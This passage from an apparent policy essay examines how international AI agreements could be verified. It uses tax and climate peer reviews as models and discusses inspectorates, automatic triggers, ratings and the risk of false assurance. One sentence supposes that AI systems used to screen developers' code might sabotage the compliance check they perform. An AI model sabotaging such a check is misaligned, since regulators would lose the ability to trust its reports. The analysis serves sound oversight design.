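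*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take the place of technology that does not exist yet. However, such access creates a political problem, because inspectors may see more than the treaty requires them to see.

As a less intrusive option, the assessors in a peer review could choose one of the regulator's tests at random and watch its staff run it on a licensed model. They would see whether the staff were competent without having to handle the model themselves. But this relies on the regulator being honest, so it could expose incompetence more easily than corruption.

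### Few hosts and few assessors

Most of the important financial centres have many partners that can comment on them, but the leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Most other states could describe the notices they had received, but would have no experience of licensing a leading developer. The officials best qualified to review the American regulator would be Chinese, and vice versa. Each side might well use the review visit to collect secrets, and each would suspect the other of doing so.

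The small number of hosts would also weaken precedent. The Global Forum compared 50 jurisdictions before it gave its first ratings. An AI body might have only two or three cases in which a regulator had supervised a leading developer for several years, hardly enough to decide what "Largely Compliant" should mean. If one of the first reports were too lenient, reviewers would have few others to compare it with and could easily miss the mistake.

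Splitting the review would reduce this problem. Any affected state can judge incident notices, so officials from many countries could review that part as peers. A permanent inspectorate could assess licensing, with staff who come from countries that host no leading developer and who are bound by strict confidentiality. The licensing assessment would no longer be peer review in the full sense, but peers have an advantage only when they have relevant experience.

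Such an inspectorate would need people who understand the models, and few people do. When Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI. Many of them work for the companies that inspectors would have to examine, and an inspector who hopes to return to one has a conflict of interest.

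Climate reviews show that a review system can struggle when its workload outgrows its staff. In *Designing the Enhanced Transparency Framework, Part 2*, Dagnet, van Asselt and colleagues (2017) studied 20 years of international reviews to suggest rules for the Paris Agreement on climate change. They found that much had worked well, but that unclear guidance, inefficiency and delays had hampered the existing climate reviews, and they feared that a growing number of reviews would make these problems worse. The most thorough type of review did the most to improve a country's own capacity but also used the most resources. They therefore suggested choosing each country's type of review by criteria such as its emissions and the quality of its earlier reports.

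The same idea suits AI even better, because the risk is more concentrated. A state without large data centres could send a short report on its contact point and its laws. The few states that host them would get the experts, and perhaps the permanent inspectors. Scher suggests that AI systems could do some of the work by screening developers' code for violations and reporting only what matters for compliance, which would also protect trade secrets. However, developers might trick the screening system, and the system might be unreliable or even sabotage the check.

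### Harm that nobody can reverse

If State S sends bank statements a year late, State R may lose some tax, but it can often still collect the rest with interest. The Global Forum can therefore review a jurisdiction, recommend changes and wait for them. An AI treaty might have to prevent harm that no later correction can undo. If someone steals a dangerous model and copies it, a recommendation to improve security will not recover the copies.

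For bulk account data, where a leak is just as permanent, the Global Forum had each partner's security checked before the first transfer. An AI treaty could do the same by requiring State S to pass a review of its law and a technical inspection of its regulator before any developer there could train a model above a certain level. This is close to the certification that Trager and colleagues propose. Its main weakness is that the leading developers are already training such models. The United States and China would be very unlikely to make them stop until an inspection was done, so the rule might end up restricting only newcomers.

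Automatic triggers could shorten the time between a warning and a response. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. Inspectors could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary pause in the use of a computing cluster, or impose partial penalties. A treaty could specify in advance which evidence leads to which step, so governments would not have to negotiate while the danger grew.

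If every reported incident led to a pause, developers would stop reporting incidents, so it would be better to penalise late reporting. A developer that gave notice within 72 hours would face only an investigation, while one that waited a month would have to stop using the model until the regulator had examined it. False alarms would still be expensive, and a rival might try to cause them. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve its use.

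### What a bad rating would cost

A financial centre depends on foreign customers and banks, so a threat to its reputation can be enough to make it change its laws. The states that host the leading AI developers depend much less on the approval of others. For example, the Global Forum criticised the United States for weakening its ownership rules, and two months later the Treasury made the change permanent.

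Climate negotiators largely gave up on penalties. Under the Paris Agreement, reviews must be "nonintrusive, nonpunitive, and respectful of national sovereignty". Dagnet and colleagues explain that governments were reluctant to cede sovereignty and worried about the obligations a review might create. Similar terms might persuade the United States and China to join an AI treaty. But a nonintrusive review would mostly check what governments had chosen to write down and could not look for hidden AI training.

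Affected states may have more leverage over AI companies than over the governments that host them. Australia's planned regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The Australian government intends to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI presumably wants to keep its Australian customers, regardless of the American government's view of international reviews.

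A rating could support laws of this kind. State R might accept the safety tests of a well-rated regulator and carry out its own tests on models from everywhere else. Developers in State S would then have a commercial reason to want a better regulator, and they would probably lobby for one. American bans on foreign airlines work in a similar way. The approach has limits, because a company may leave a small market rather than meet its demands, and a military project has no customers to lose. It would work best if a large group of states applied the same rating.

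### A first layer or false assurance

The case for starting with peer review is mainly practical. It needs no new chips or sensors, and officials already know how to do it. It would also find the gaps that make other checks pointless. Advanced equipment is little use to a regulator that cannot legally enter a data centre, and tracing an incident is little use if nobody has the job of telling the affected state. States like Australia would have somewhere to take complaints and could see whether others had the same experience. The visits might also build some of the trust that governments need before they allow stricter inspections. The Global Forum's standard became much more demanding after members had been through one round of reviews.

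However, a good rating could make people feel safer than they should. Journalists and ministers would read "Compliant" on licensing as evidence that State S was not training anything dangerous in secret, when the assessors had only found its paperwork in order. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they will monitor only the computing power that states choose to show them. A state that wanted to cheat could welcome the reviewers, then cite its good grade whenever another government voiced a suspicion. Other governments might also spend less on intelligence or technical inspection because they thought the reviews had dealt with the problem. A mistaken good grade in tax costs some revenue, but in AI it could lead a government to relax its own precautions at the wrong moment.

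Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different duties. Peer review could work well for checking incident notices, once developers had to search their logs, and fairly well for assessing a country's law and regulator. It cannot show that nobody is secretly training a model. Much of the danger comes from using a single grade for all these duties.

The tax ratings are a poor model for reviewing hidden AI training, because the Global Forum usually rates an untested system "Largely Compliant". An AI review should mark the absence of hidden training as "not verified" until technical inspectors have looked for it. The review should then state the size of the smallest site they could have found. The other ratings could expire after a year unless monitoring confirmed them. An honest host might resent getting the same label as a cheat, but the label would give it a reason to admit inspectors,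 because it could not replace the label without them.
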